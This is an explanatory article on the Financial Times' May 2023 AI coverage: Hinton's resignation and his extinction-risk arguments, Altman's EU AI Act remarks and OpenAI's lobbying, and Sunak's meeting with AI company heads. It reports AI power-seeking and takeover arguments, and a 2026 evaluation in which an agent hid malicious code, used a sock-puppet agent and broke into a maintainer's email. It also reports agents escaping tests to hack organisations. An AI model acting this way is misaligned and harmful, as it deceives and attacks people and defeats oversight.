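# The Financial Times and AI in May 2023: Hinton, Altman and extinction risk

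## What had happened in AI by May 2023, and why did Geoffrey Hinton leave Google?

In May 2023 the Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper, reported four events that brought the idea that AI could endanger humanity into ordinary political and business news. Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist whose research underlies most modern AI, left Google and began to warn about the technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company might leave the European Union. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of three AI companies in Downing Street. On 30 May several hundred researchers and executives, including Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

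That last date fell exactly six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes fluent text on request. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, an internet record according to the New Statesman (2023), a British political weekly. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, put a chatbot into its Bing search engine. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. GPT-4 is a foundation model, a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. EU law now calls this a "general-purpose AI model". OpenAI's declared purpose was to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

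A week after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, counted more than 1,100 prominent signatories, including Elon Musk. The total later passed 27,000, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, but no leading laboratory stopped.

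Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a world where people survive but machines make every decision forever. Reporters in 2023 seldom distinguished the two, and neither did Hinton, who used "existential threat" sometimes to mean that humans might die out and sometimes to mean that machines might take charge.

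On 26 May 2023 the FT's editor, Roula Khalaf, published a letter on how its newsroom would use AI. *FT editor in chief Khalaf on how it will use artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2023) reprints the main passages. Khalaf described AI models as prediction engines that learn from the past, and wrote that they fabricate facts, references and links and reproduce historic biases. She promised that FT journalism would still be "reported and written by humans", that the paper would publish no photorealistic AI images, and that it would tell readers when it used AI in graphics. A newsroom team would test the tools on tasks such as data mining and translation, and record its experiments in an internal register. Her concerns were accuracy and trust, and she did not mention extinction. In April 2024 the FT agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI, so OpenAI has since been a business partner as well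 as a company the FT covers.

### The resignation

Hinton was 75 when he left Google and had worked on neural networks for half a century. These are programs made of many simple connected units, and they learn by changing the strengths of the connections, called weights. In 1986 he and his co-authors published a paper on backpropagation, a method for working out how to change each weight to reduce the network's error. Most of the field ignored neural networks until 2012, when he and two students in Toronto built one that beat all rivals at recognising objects in pictures. Google bought their three-person company for $44 million, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for the next ten years. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

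The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on Monday 1 May. The FT followed with a profile by Madhumita Murgia and Richard Waters, which The Irish Times (2023) ran under licence, crediting both writers. The profile refers to a talk on Wednesday 3 May as that week's news, so it was written within days of the announcement.

Murgia and Waters attributed Hinton's resignation to his loyalty to Google in an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out*. They gave an example from 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work with the US military. Hinton shared the objection but complained privately to Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, instead of signing. Bengio told the FT that the resignation had not surprised him, because Hinton was too loyal to criticise Google while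 he still worked there. Hinton told the New York Times that he had not signed the pause letter either, because he had not wanted to criticise Google or any other company in public until he had quit.

Hinton was now free to air his fears. He expected misinformation to flood public life and AI to take more jobs than people had predicted. He also expected AI to make the rich richer and the poor poorer, which he thought makes a society more violent. Competition, in his view, had ended companies' restraint. He told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview, that Google had chatbots early and held them back, but that only a company with a clear lead can do that. Once Microsoft put OpenAI's work on the market, Google had to follow. For the same reason, he gave a pause no chance, since China would carry on if the West stopped.

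Hinton's account of his departure was generous to Google. On the day the news broke, he wrote on Twitter that he had not left in order to attack the company, which had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). But Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* set his tweet beside an April Bloomberg report in which many Google employees complained of ethical lapses in the company's AI work.

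The published accounts of Hinton's departure disagree on three points, of which the date is the easiest to settle. The FT reported that he quit "last week", while the New Statesman gave 31 March. According to Popular Science, he told Google of his decision in March and spoke to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 27 April, the Thursday before the news broke. The New Statesman was probably referring to when he gave notice, and the FT to his conversation with Pichai.

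The New York Times wrote that a part of Hinton now regretted his life's work, and other outlets soon dropped the "part". On 3 May someone asked him about it on stage, and the FT printed his answer, "I don't really have regrets about what I do". He had told Lazarus much the same within minutes of the New York Times story appearing. The work had been a wise decision at the time, he said, because the benefits looked certain and the risks far off. The New York Times gave the regret in its reporter's words and quoted Hinton directly only on how he consoled himself, with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. His own words on two occasions that week are better evidence than the reporter's wording, though they don't rule out some unease.

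Hinton's reasons for leaving are harder to establish because his accounts differ. In September 2025 he told the FT that he had not quit in order to speak freely. Ma (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment*, relayed the interview for Fortune. Hinton said that he was 75, programmed less well than he used to and had plenty left to watch on Netflix, and that since he was leaving anyway, he thought he could talk about the risks. Yet in May 2023 he had told MIT Technology Review, in a remark Taylor quoted, that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said. In his interview with Lazarus, he called his reasons complicated and put age first, then the wish to praise Google credibly from outside, then the self-censorship that comes with working for any organisation. He had cited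 age from the start, but most newspapers, including the FT, emphasised his wish to speak freely.

### Copies that share what they learn

The FT reported that Hinton had always thought the existential danger was a long way off but had recently changed his mind. The profile did not go into his technical reason, which he spent much of that month explaining.

Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed brains were better than the programs that imitated them. PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, shook that assumption. So did an idea about hardware, which he laid out in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May. His abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), starts from the fact that digital computers keep software separate from hardware. The same model can therefore run on many machines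 at once. Each copy can train on different data, and the copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

To see how the averaging works, suppose a model has two weights, its estimates of the price of an apple and the price of a pear, and both start at zero. Copy A trains only on receipts for single apples at £2, and copy B only on receipts for single pears at £4. In each round, each copy computes the change that would make its estimate match its receipt. The machines then average the two sets of changes and apply the average to both copies.

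| Round | Change from copy A (apple, pear) | Change from copy B (apple, pear) | Average | Weights now in both copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2, 0 | 0, +4 | +1, +2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | +1, 0 | 0, +2 | +0.5, +1 | 1.5, 3 |
| 3 | +0.5, 0 | 0, +1 | +0.25, +0.5 | 1.75, 3.5 |

The remaining error halves every round. After ten rounds, both copies price an apple and a pear to within half a penny, though copy A's training data included no pears and copy B's included no apples. The same principle applies to a thousand copies and a trillion weights.

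The trick works only if each weight means the same thing in both copies. Brains do not meet that condition, because no two people have the same wiring. The strength of a connection in one head is of no use in another, so people can pass on knowledge only when the learner imitates what the teacher says and does. That works well enough for a simple fact like the price of a pear, but it is long and painful for quantum mechanics, Hinton's own example in the talk that Brown reported. When a brain dies, its knowledge is also lost, while the weights of a digital model can be moved to a new machine.

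Taylor reported that Hinton asked the BBC to imagine 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Hinton thought this kind of sharing explains how a chatbot can know much more than any person with far fewer connections to store it in. He told the New Statesman that a chatbot has about one trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

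This is right as a description of training, since developers do train large models on many chips in roughly this way. But the word "instantly", which Hinton used more than once, goes too far. The copies of ChatGPT that the public used in 2023 had fixed weights and did not learn from one another's conversations. The sharing happened earlier, while OpenAI was training the model. The argument also concerns only knowledge, and a system could know everything without being a threat to anyone.

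Hinton's second argument for the threat concerned subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system adopts to reach the aim its users set. He told Lazarus that people will let AI systems choose their own subgoals because that makes the systems efficient. Control over one's surroundings helps with nearly any goal, so a capable system will soon adopt the subgoal of getting more control. He compared this to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up. If several such systems existed, the one best at copying itself would crowd out the others, and that competition would not reward kindness to humans. A system would not need a body, either. At the 3 May talk he said that a machine that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would know how to get people to pull the levers for it.

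Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but the two arguments together led him to say in May 2023 that it was perhaps 20 years away, perhaps five. He did not want to put a number on the chance of disaster, but when Lazarus pressed him, he said that with two possible outcomes and very little understanding of either, one should say 50 per cent. This is not a meaningful estimate, because it comes from counting the outcomes, and counting three (extinction, survival under machine rule, and neither) would give one third.

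The FT said an academic colleague, whom it did not name, had persuaded Hinton to speak out. The New Statesman named Roger Grosse, an AI researcher at Toronto. Hinton had emailed Grosse in February that he saw a good chance of humanity ending within twenty years. Even so, he had trouble feeling what he argued. "I just believe it intellectually," he told the magazine's Harry Lambert.

### LeCun and other critics

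LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a friend of Hinton's for decades, thought the fear was baseless, calling an AI takeover very improbable and fairly easy to prevent. He pointed out that Hinton had been thinking about the subject for only a couple of months and that Hinton's past predictions about jobs had been wrong. These are fair comments on Hinton's forecasting, but they don't address the argument about copies.

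According to the New Statesman, LeCun argued that AI was still "missing something big". In his view, babies and animals understand how the world works but language models do not, because understanding comes from acting on the world and a model trained on text has never done so. Hinton replied that this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes. He said that understanding is just the updating of what a system knows, not an inner essence, and that ChatGPT does this.

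The joke refutes the strict version of LeCun's claim but not a weaker one, since astrophysicists dropped and threw things as children, before they ever thought about black holes. Hinton partly conceded this when he told Lambert that handling objects changes a lot about how one understands them. He expected later systems to see images and control robots, so he considered the gap temporary.

Hinton and LeCun also disagreed about whether people could control AI. LeCun believed that engineers could write an objective, the quantity a system tries to maximise, that would keep the system from doing harm. Bengio, who sided with Hinton, replied that in his experience it is very hard to write an objective that does exactly what its author wants, and the system usually finds loopholes. When Lambert suggested that people could switch a dangerous machine off, Hinton said that by then they would depend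 on it completely.

Others doubted the premise about goals. Lambert noticed that Hinton kept attributing human motives to language models, and Hinton agreed that nobody knew what motives the existing ones had, if any. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Grosse thought this was irrelevant because a system could influence people without being conscious. David Barber, who directed the AI centre at University College London, made the better objection that nobody gave these systems the agency they would need to carry out a threat. Michael Luck of King's College London mainly disputed the danger's priority, putting it behind biased systems that already helped to decide on loans and job applications.

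Barber described the chatbots of 2023 accurately. Developers have since built agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and one case from 2026 looks much like Hinton's subgoals. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported it from a lecture by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When the software's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email. This is one episode, retold by a speaker who was arguing that the danger is near. It also shows deception in the service of an assigned task, which falls short of gathering power for general use. But it provides some evidence for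 the first step in Hinton's argument, that a system told to reach a goal may treat people as obstacles and manipulate them.

### What Hinton has said since

Hinton won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and kept giving warnings. The FT interviewed him again on 4 September 2025, according to DigiconAsia's *"Godfather of AI" issues sweeping critique of capitalistic leveraging of AI* (2025). His views on work and money had hardly changed. According to Ma, he told the FT that the rich would use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment and soaring profits, and he blamed capitalism for this, not the technology. He dismissed Altman's proposal of a universal basic income because it would do nothing for the dignity people get from a job. Fortune (2025) reported that two months later an interviewer asked him whether the industry's huge investments could pay off without destroying jobs,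 and he said he believed they could not.

LeCun's complaint about his record on jobs still had some force then. Ma noted that layoffs had not spiked, and cited a New York Fed survey in which firms using AI were much more likely to retrain staff than to dismiss them. The signs of harm were at entry level, where recent graduates were finding fewer openings.

Hinton had become willing to estimate a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity once it is far more intelligent than people. He has not published a calculation behind the range, so it is best taken as a considered hunch. In the same FT interview, he said "we have no idea" what the future holds and that anyone who claims to know is being silly. He also warned that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and said that China was taking the dangers more seriously than the Trump administration.

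In November 2026 Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures, three evenings of public talks in Toronto. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that the lecturer, Christiano, opened by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would run things and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. That is an existential risk even if everyone lives, though he thought it reasonably likely that many would die.

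In Field's account, Hinton said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to control it. Companies train their models on people's ratings of the answers, but both men called this a temporary fix, because a system that produces answers people like may still be pursuing a different goal. Hinton said that supervising such a system would be like a five-year-old supervising an adult. He added that there are few examples in nature of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. He had said almost the same to the New Yorker in 2015, when he did not expect machines to match the brain before 2070.

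## Did Sam Altman threaten to take OpenAI out of the European Union?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. On 24 May, in London, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Within two days a European commissioner had accused him of blackmail, and Altman had written that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

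### Three days in May

Altman was on a world tour of 17 cities, partly to talk about regulation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI could leave EU over proposed AI law* (2023). On Wednesday 24 May, the day he met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, he also spoke to a full lecture theatre at University College London (UCL). Perrigo (2023) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, which TIME published that evening.

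Altman told the audience, "I am an optimist." He thought AI would force societies to rethink how they distribute wealth, and he told Perrigo that OpenAI would start campaigning on the subject in 2024, when its five-year study of universal basic income was due to end. He worried about disinformation that played on each reader's biases, but blamed social media more than language models. He said GPT-4 could write any amount of disinformation, but it would do little harm unless somebody spread it.

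A handful of protesters stood outside, one with a sign that read "Stop the suicide AGI race". Altman came out and spoke to them briefly. One protester, Gideon Futerman, a 20-year-old Oxford student, said afterwards that Altman had told them safety could not be separated from capabilities, that OpenAI was not in a race and that he did not think anyone could stop the development.

Altman made his remarks about leaving the EU to reporters on the sidelines of the event. He had met EU regulators during the tour and had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft. TIME reported the story first, and Reuters followed the same day. The FT published similar remarks on Thursday 25 May and presented them as a sign of a transatlantic rift over how to control AI. Its article is behind a paywall, but SiliconANGLE quoted the main line that day.

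The FT's article provoked Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he wrote on Twitter. He denied that Europe's rules were holding up generative AI, which produces text and images, and pointed to his idea of a voluntary pact to cover the years before the law applied.

Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian member of the European Parliament who was leading its work on the Act, told Reuters that he did not expect the Act to be diluted "anytime soon" and invited Altman to explain his concerns in person. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, said that she and her colleagues should not let American companies blackmail them. If OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety, she said, its systems were not fit for the European market. Two sources told Reuters that Altman had cancelled a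 visit to Brussels planned for that week, as reported in The Star's *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash*. OpenAI did not comment, and nobody gave a reason for the cancellation.

By then Altman was in Munich and sounded milder. He said that governments should be proactive about AI and that "there is a version of the European AI Act that can be good" (The Star, 2023). On Friday 26 May he tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe.

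### Warning or threat?

| Report | Altman's words | How the outlet described them |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, 24 May | "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" | OpenAI "could" cease operating; Altman "warns" |
| Reuters, 24 May | "The current draft of the EU AI Act would be over-regulating" | OpenAI "might consider leaving" if it could not comply |
| FT, 25 May | "We will try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating" | A sign of a transatlantic rift |
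| Reuters, 25 May | The same sentence about over-regulating | Altman "threatened" that OpenAI might leave |

TIME and the FT both reported Altman as saying that OpenAI would try to comply and would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Reuters changed its description overnight. Its first story, which Rappler carried, said OpenAI would try to comply before it considered pulling out. The second left that out and used the word "threatened", although it quoted nothing new from Altman about leaving.

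Taken literally, his statement is close to a truism, because a company that cannot obey a country's law cannot lawfully do business there. OpenAI had just faced this problem in Italy, where the privacy regulator ordered it at the end of March to stop processing local users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for a few weeks, added privacy measures including a form for requesting the deletion of personal information, and then restored access.

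But a conditional can still be a threat if the speaker controls the condition and wants to change the listener's behaviour. "If you don't pay, we'll cancel the match" is a threat, unlike "if it rains, we'll cancel the match". Altman's "can't" could fit either kind of statement. He spoke of "technical limits to what's possible", which suggests a requirement that no engineer could meet. But he did not name one, and companies also say they can't comply when they mean it would cost too much.

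He also chose to speak while lawmakers were still writing the law. He told Reuters he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back", and suggested that they could change the definition of general-purpose AI. So he was trying to influence the text, and TIME's word "warning" describes that fairly. His purpose could be read as a threat, but that word describes his statement poorly, especially if a report leaves out his promise to try to comply.

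It would not have been a very credible threat either. Nils Rauer, a technology lawyer, told Reuters that OpenAI was unlikely to give up a market of nearly 500 million people. Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI can't leave, won't leave Europe* quoted Altman as saying he was using the tour to look for a location for a European research office. This is weaker evidence, because Tech Wire Asia credited the quotation to TIME, whose report on the UCL event does not contain it.

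Altman's tweet of 26 May softened his earlier statement about leaving Europe but did not withdraw its condition. A company can have no plans to leave and still expect to do so if the law makes it impossible to stay. DW nevertheless called the tweet a U-turn, and ITPro described it similarly in the headline *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*.

### What Altman objected to

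The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. High-risk uses, such as in hiring or education, carry heavy safety and documentation duties. This works well for a program with a single purpose, but a foundation model such as GPT-4 has many, so lawmakers drafting the Act had to decide whether it should count as high-risk because somebody might use it that way.

A small recruitment firm might build a tool on GPT-4 that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. OpenAI did not design GPT-4 for this and may not know the firm is using it this way. If the law treats any model that can serve a high-risk use as high-risk itself, OpenAI must meet the full duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight for GPT-4 as a whole, including for customers who use it only for low-risk tasks such as writing poems. If the law covers only the ranking tool, the duties fall on the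 recruitment firm, which has never seen the training data and cannot change the model.

Altman was objecting to the first arrangement. Perrigo reported that the wording in May could have put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the high-risk category. Altman said the law was "not inherently flawed" but that "the subtle details here really matter". He had a reasonable point, since no company can list every use of a general model in advance. The second arrangement also has a serious weakness, because only the model's maker can correct a bias that comes from its training.

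On 11 May two committees of the European Parliament had added separate duties for the makers of foundation models. The makers would have to identify and reduce risks, register their work in an EU database, label AI-generated content and prevent illegal content, according to SiliconANGLE. They would also have to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Reuters reported that some lawmakers had first wanted to ban the use of copyrighted material but had settled for disclosure.

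Tudorache said he saw no reason why a company would shy away from transparency. One obvious reason is that authors could use a list of copyrighted works to work out whom to sue. But Altman did not complain about copyright in any of the remarks that TIME, Reuters or SiliconANGLE quoted. The reporters mentioned the disclosure rule alongside what he said, so readers could easily have concluded that he wanted to escape it.

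### The charge of hypocrisy

Altman criticised the European draft in London eight days after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency and six days before he signed the extinction statement. The best evidence that OpenAI's private position differed from its public one came out on 20 June, when Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission, the EU's executive, through freedom of information requests.

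Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

In September 2022 OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper with more specific requests. It argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's model, was not a high-risk system "by itself", though customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or pictures could pass for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It said some uses in hiring and education should not count as high-risk either, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would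 then review. It also wanted to be allowed to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment.

OpenAI got much of this. The text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment, no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and exempted systems that merely help people to decide. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected as soon as anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents do not show how much of the result was due to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the Act had since changed a great deal, and that it supported the EU's goal.

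Altman's two positions are partly compatible. Rémi Bourgeot, an economist at The Conference Board, pointed out that the licences Altman proposed were only for models above a certain level of capability. The European draft could have put full duties on GPT-3, a model from 2020. Someone who mainly fears future systems could sincerely want strict rules for them and light rules for present ones. At UCL, Altman said he wanted "something between the traditional European approach and the traditional U.S. approach", which fits this view but is too vague to test.

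The reasoning in the white paper is harder to reconcile with the Senate testimony. OpenAI told Brussels that the risk came from how customers used a model, and Altman argued similarly at UCL when he blamed disinformation on those who spread it. Licensing powerful models makes sense only if some models are dangerous whoever uses them. His preferences also suited OpenAI's interests. A licensing agency was a distant prospect that a rich company could afford, while the EU's duties would have applied to products already on sale. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore fair when applied to OpenAI's opposition to the rules closest to binding it, but the documents do not prove that Altman was insincere in wanting regulation.

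Google was more diplomatic. On 23 May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued in an FT opinion article that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. The next day, as Altman spoke in London, Pichai met EU officials and asked for rules that "did not stifle innovation". Quartz contrasted Google's "proactive" approach with that of companies waiting to see what the law would be. The difference was mostly in tone, since Google had also lobbied to move the burden from the makers of general models to the companies that apply them.

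### How the law turned out

The industry nearly won more in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that month, and he was back within days. Supporters of strict rules cited the turmoil in arguing their case, and the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) quotes one of them: "We cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders."

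The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gives different duties to the maker of a model and the company that puts it to a high-risk use. In the recruitment example, the recruitment firm takes on the high-risk duties when it gives a general system the purpose of recruitment. As the maker of a general-purpose model, OpenAI must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content.

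Tougher rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. With 300 billion weights and the same text, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

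The makers of models above the threshold must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These rules resemble Altman's proposal to the Senate, except that a company must notify the Commission but does not need a licence to release a model. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, because as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

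The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice to show companies how to comply. In March 2025, copyright holders complained that the draft code set the bar "so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors, Fortune (2025) reported. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced that it would sign the code and said that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers, much as Rauer had thought. In a later policy paper, OpenAI (2026) said that it had been the first American developer to sign, and added that "Europe must not stand in its own way".

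The high-risk rules are taking longer to come into force. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

The rift the FT wrote about in 2023 has widened. President Trump's administration has rolled back American AI rules and objected to European ones. In June 2026 Altman told leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, not to "cede responsibilities" to AI companies, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He also stressed that OpenAI was an American company subject to American law. Two months later the EU applied stricter rules to ChatGPT under its online safety law, the Digital Services Act, the FT reported in an article reprinted by The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*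 (2026). At the time, the US government was complaining about EU fines on companies such as Elon Musk's X.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Its first inquiry concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies.

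Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether its rules for the most powerful models cover these incidents, in which agents did damage during tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

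## What did Rishi Sunak's meeting with three AI company heads change?

While the EU was drafting the AI Act, the British government had decided against a new AI law. On 29 March 2023 it published a white paper (a statement of policy plans) that set out a "pro-innovation" approach. Existing regulators for fields such as competition, human rights and health and safety would share responsibility for AI, according to Reuters's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). The regulators were to follow five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a right to contest decisions, according to *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

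Under this plan, a firm that used GPT-4 to rank job applicants would answer to the data-protection regulator for how it used the applicants' personal details and to the equality regulator for any discrimination. No regulator was responsible for checking whether GPT-4 itself could do something dangerous.

### The meeting of 24 May

Eight weeks later Sunak and Chloe Smith, the science secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They called AI "the defining technology of our time" and said it needed "the right guardrails" in a joint statement, included in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The group discussed voluntary safety measures for the companies and international cooperation on regulation. The three company heads agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce,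 a new government team with £100 million. The statement set no deadlines and mentioned no new rules.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, drawing on two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from polite talk about the British economy to the risks of AI. In this account, he invited them to a summit Britain was planning for the autumn and persuaded each of them to let the government test new models before release. The joint statement mentioned neither the summit nor the testing.

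According to TIME, Sunak asked the three why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That describes the extinction statement, which was not published until six days after the meeting. He may have seen it early, since its organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it, or TIME's sources may have remembered two events as one.

The Guardian reported that Downing Street had acknowledged the "existential" risk of AI for the first time. The evidence is one sentence in the joint statement, which says Sunak and the executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". "Acknowledged" is fair because the prime minister's office put its name to a statement that counts existential threats among "the risks of the technology", though the statement does not quote Sunak on the subject or identify who raised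 it. "For the first time" may be true of Downing Street but not of the whole government, whose National AI Strategy had already promised in 2021 to take seriously the long-term risk of AGI whose goals differ from people's.

Sunak's tone had also begun to change before the meeting. At the G7 summit in Japan a few days earlier, he admitted that Britain might need new regulation, according to City AM's *How Rishi Sunak is trying to strike a balance on AI regulation*.

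### Between "draconian" and "blasé"

After the meeting, the FT reported that British officials wanted a middle course on AI rules. Verdict (2023), a business technology site, summarized it as less "draconian" than the EU's rules but stricter than the "blasé" attitude of the United States.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at Bristol, objected that the British approach "can hardly be considered stringent at all". His article *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) noted that even the Information Commissioner's Office, one of the regulators the white paper relied on, had pointed out shortcomings in the approach. The white paper's principles created no statutory duties, so a company that ignored the transparency principle would have broken no law unless it also broke an existing one, such as data protection law.

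He was right about this, and Britain soon looked worse in comparison with America. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The supposedly blasé United States had this binding requirement, which Britain lacked, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Sanchez-Graells also suspected Sunak's motives, because he thought a country trying to build a "British ChatGPT" might want to shape the world's rules to suit itself. But he exaggerated when he claimed that experts agreed the risk of AI wiping out humanity was "close to zero". Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement a week before his article appeared. His complaint about weak rules does not depend on that claim, because weak rules also give people little protection from discrimination.

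### The taskforce and Ian Hogarth

The government had set up the taskforce before Sunak met the three executives. Sanchez-Graells dated its launch to March and TIME to April. Its stated mission was to secure "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models. The New Statesman pointed out in June that the April press release had focused more on building models than on safety. Under the joint statement of 24 May, the taskforce was to both improve public services and advance AI safety. By 12 June Sunak was describing its work as "cutting-edge safety research".

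The meeting did not create the team or provide its money. It may have helped to change the team's purpose, but Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement came in the same few weeks, and nobody can separate the effects of the three.

In June the government made the new purpose clear by appointing as chair Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who had published an essay in the FT in April called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. The essay opens at a dinner party in London in February 2023, where Hogarth asked a researcher how far away AGI was and was told it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth thought the abbreviation AGI hid how much was at stake, so he wrote of "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligent machine that develops without supervision and can transform the world around it.

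He wrote that such a machine might bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", in a passage that Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes. Like Hinton, he saw a danger in the companies' race as well as in the technology. He urged the companies to cooperate and to spend more on alignment, research that aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend. He wanted legislators to question the heads of the laboratories under oath. He also proposed an international agency modelled on Cern, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to take over research on AGI and so remove the commercial reason to race.

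The essay closes with Hogarth's younger sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015 while her family hoped for a new treatment. He said this was why he understood the wish to believe in AI's promises.

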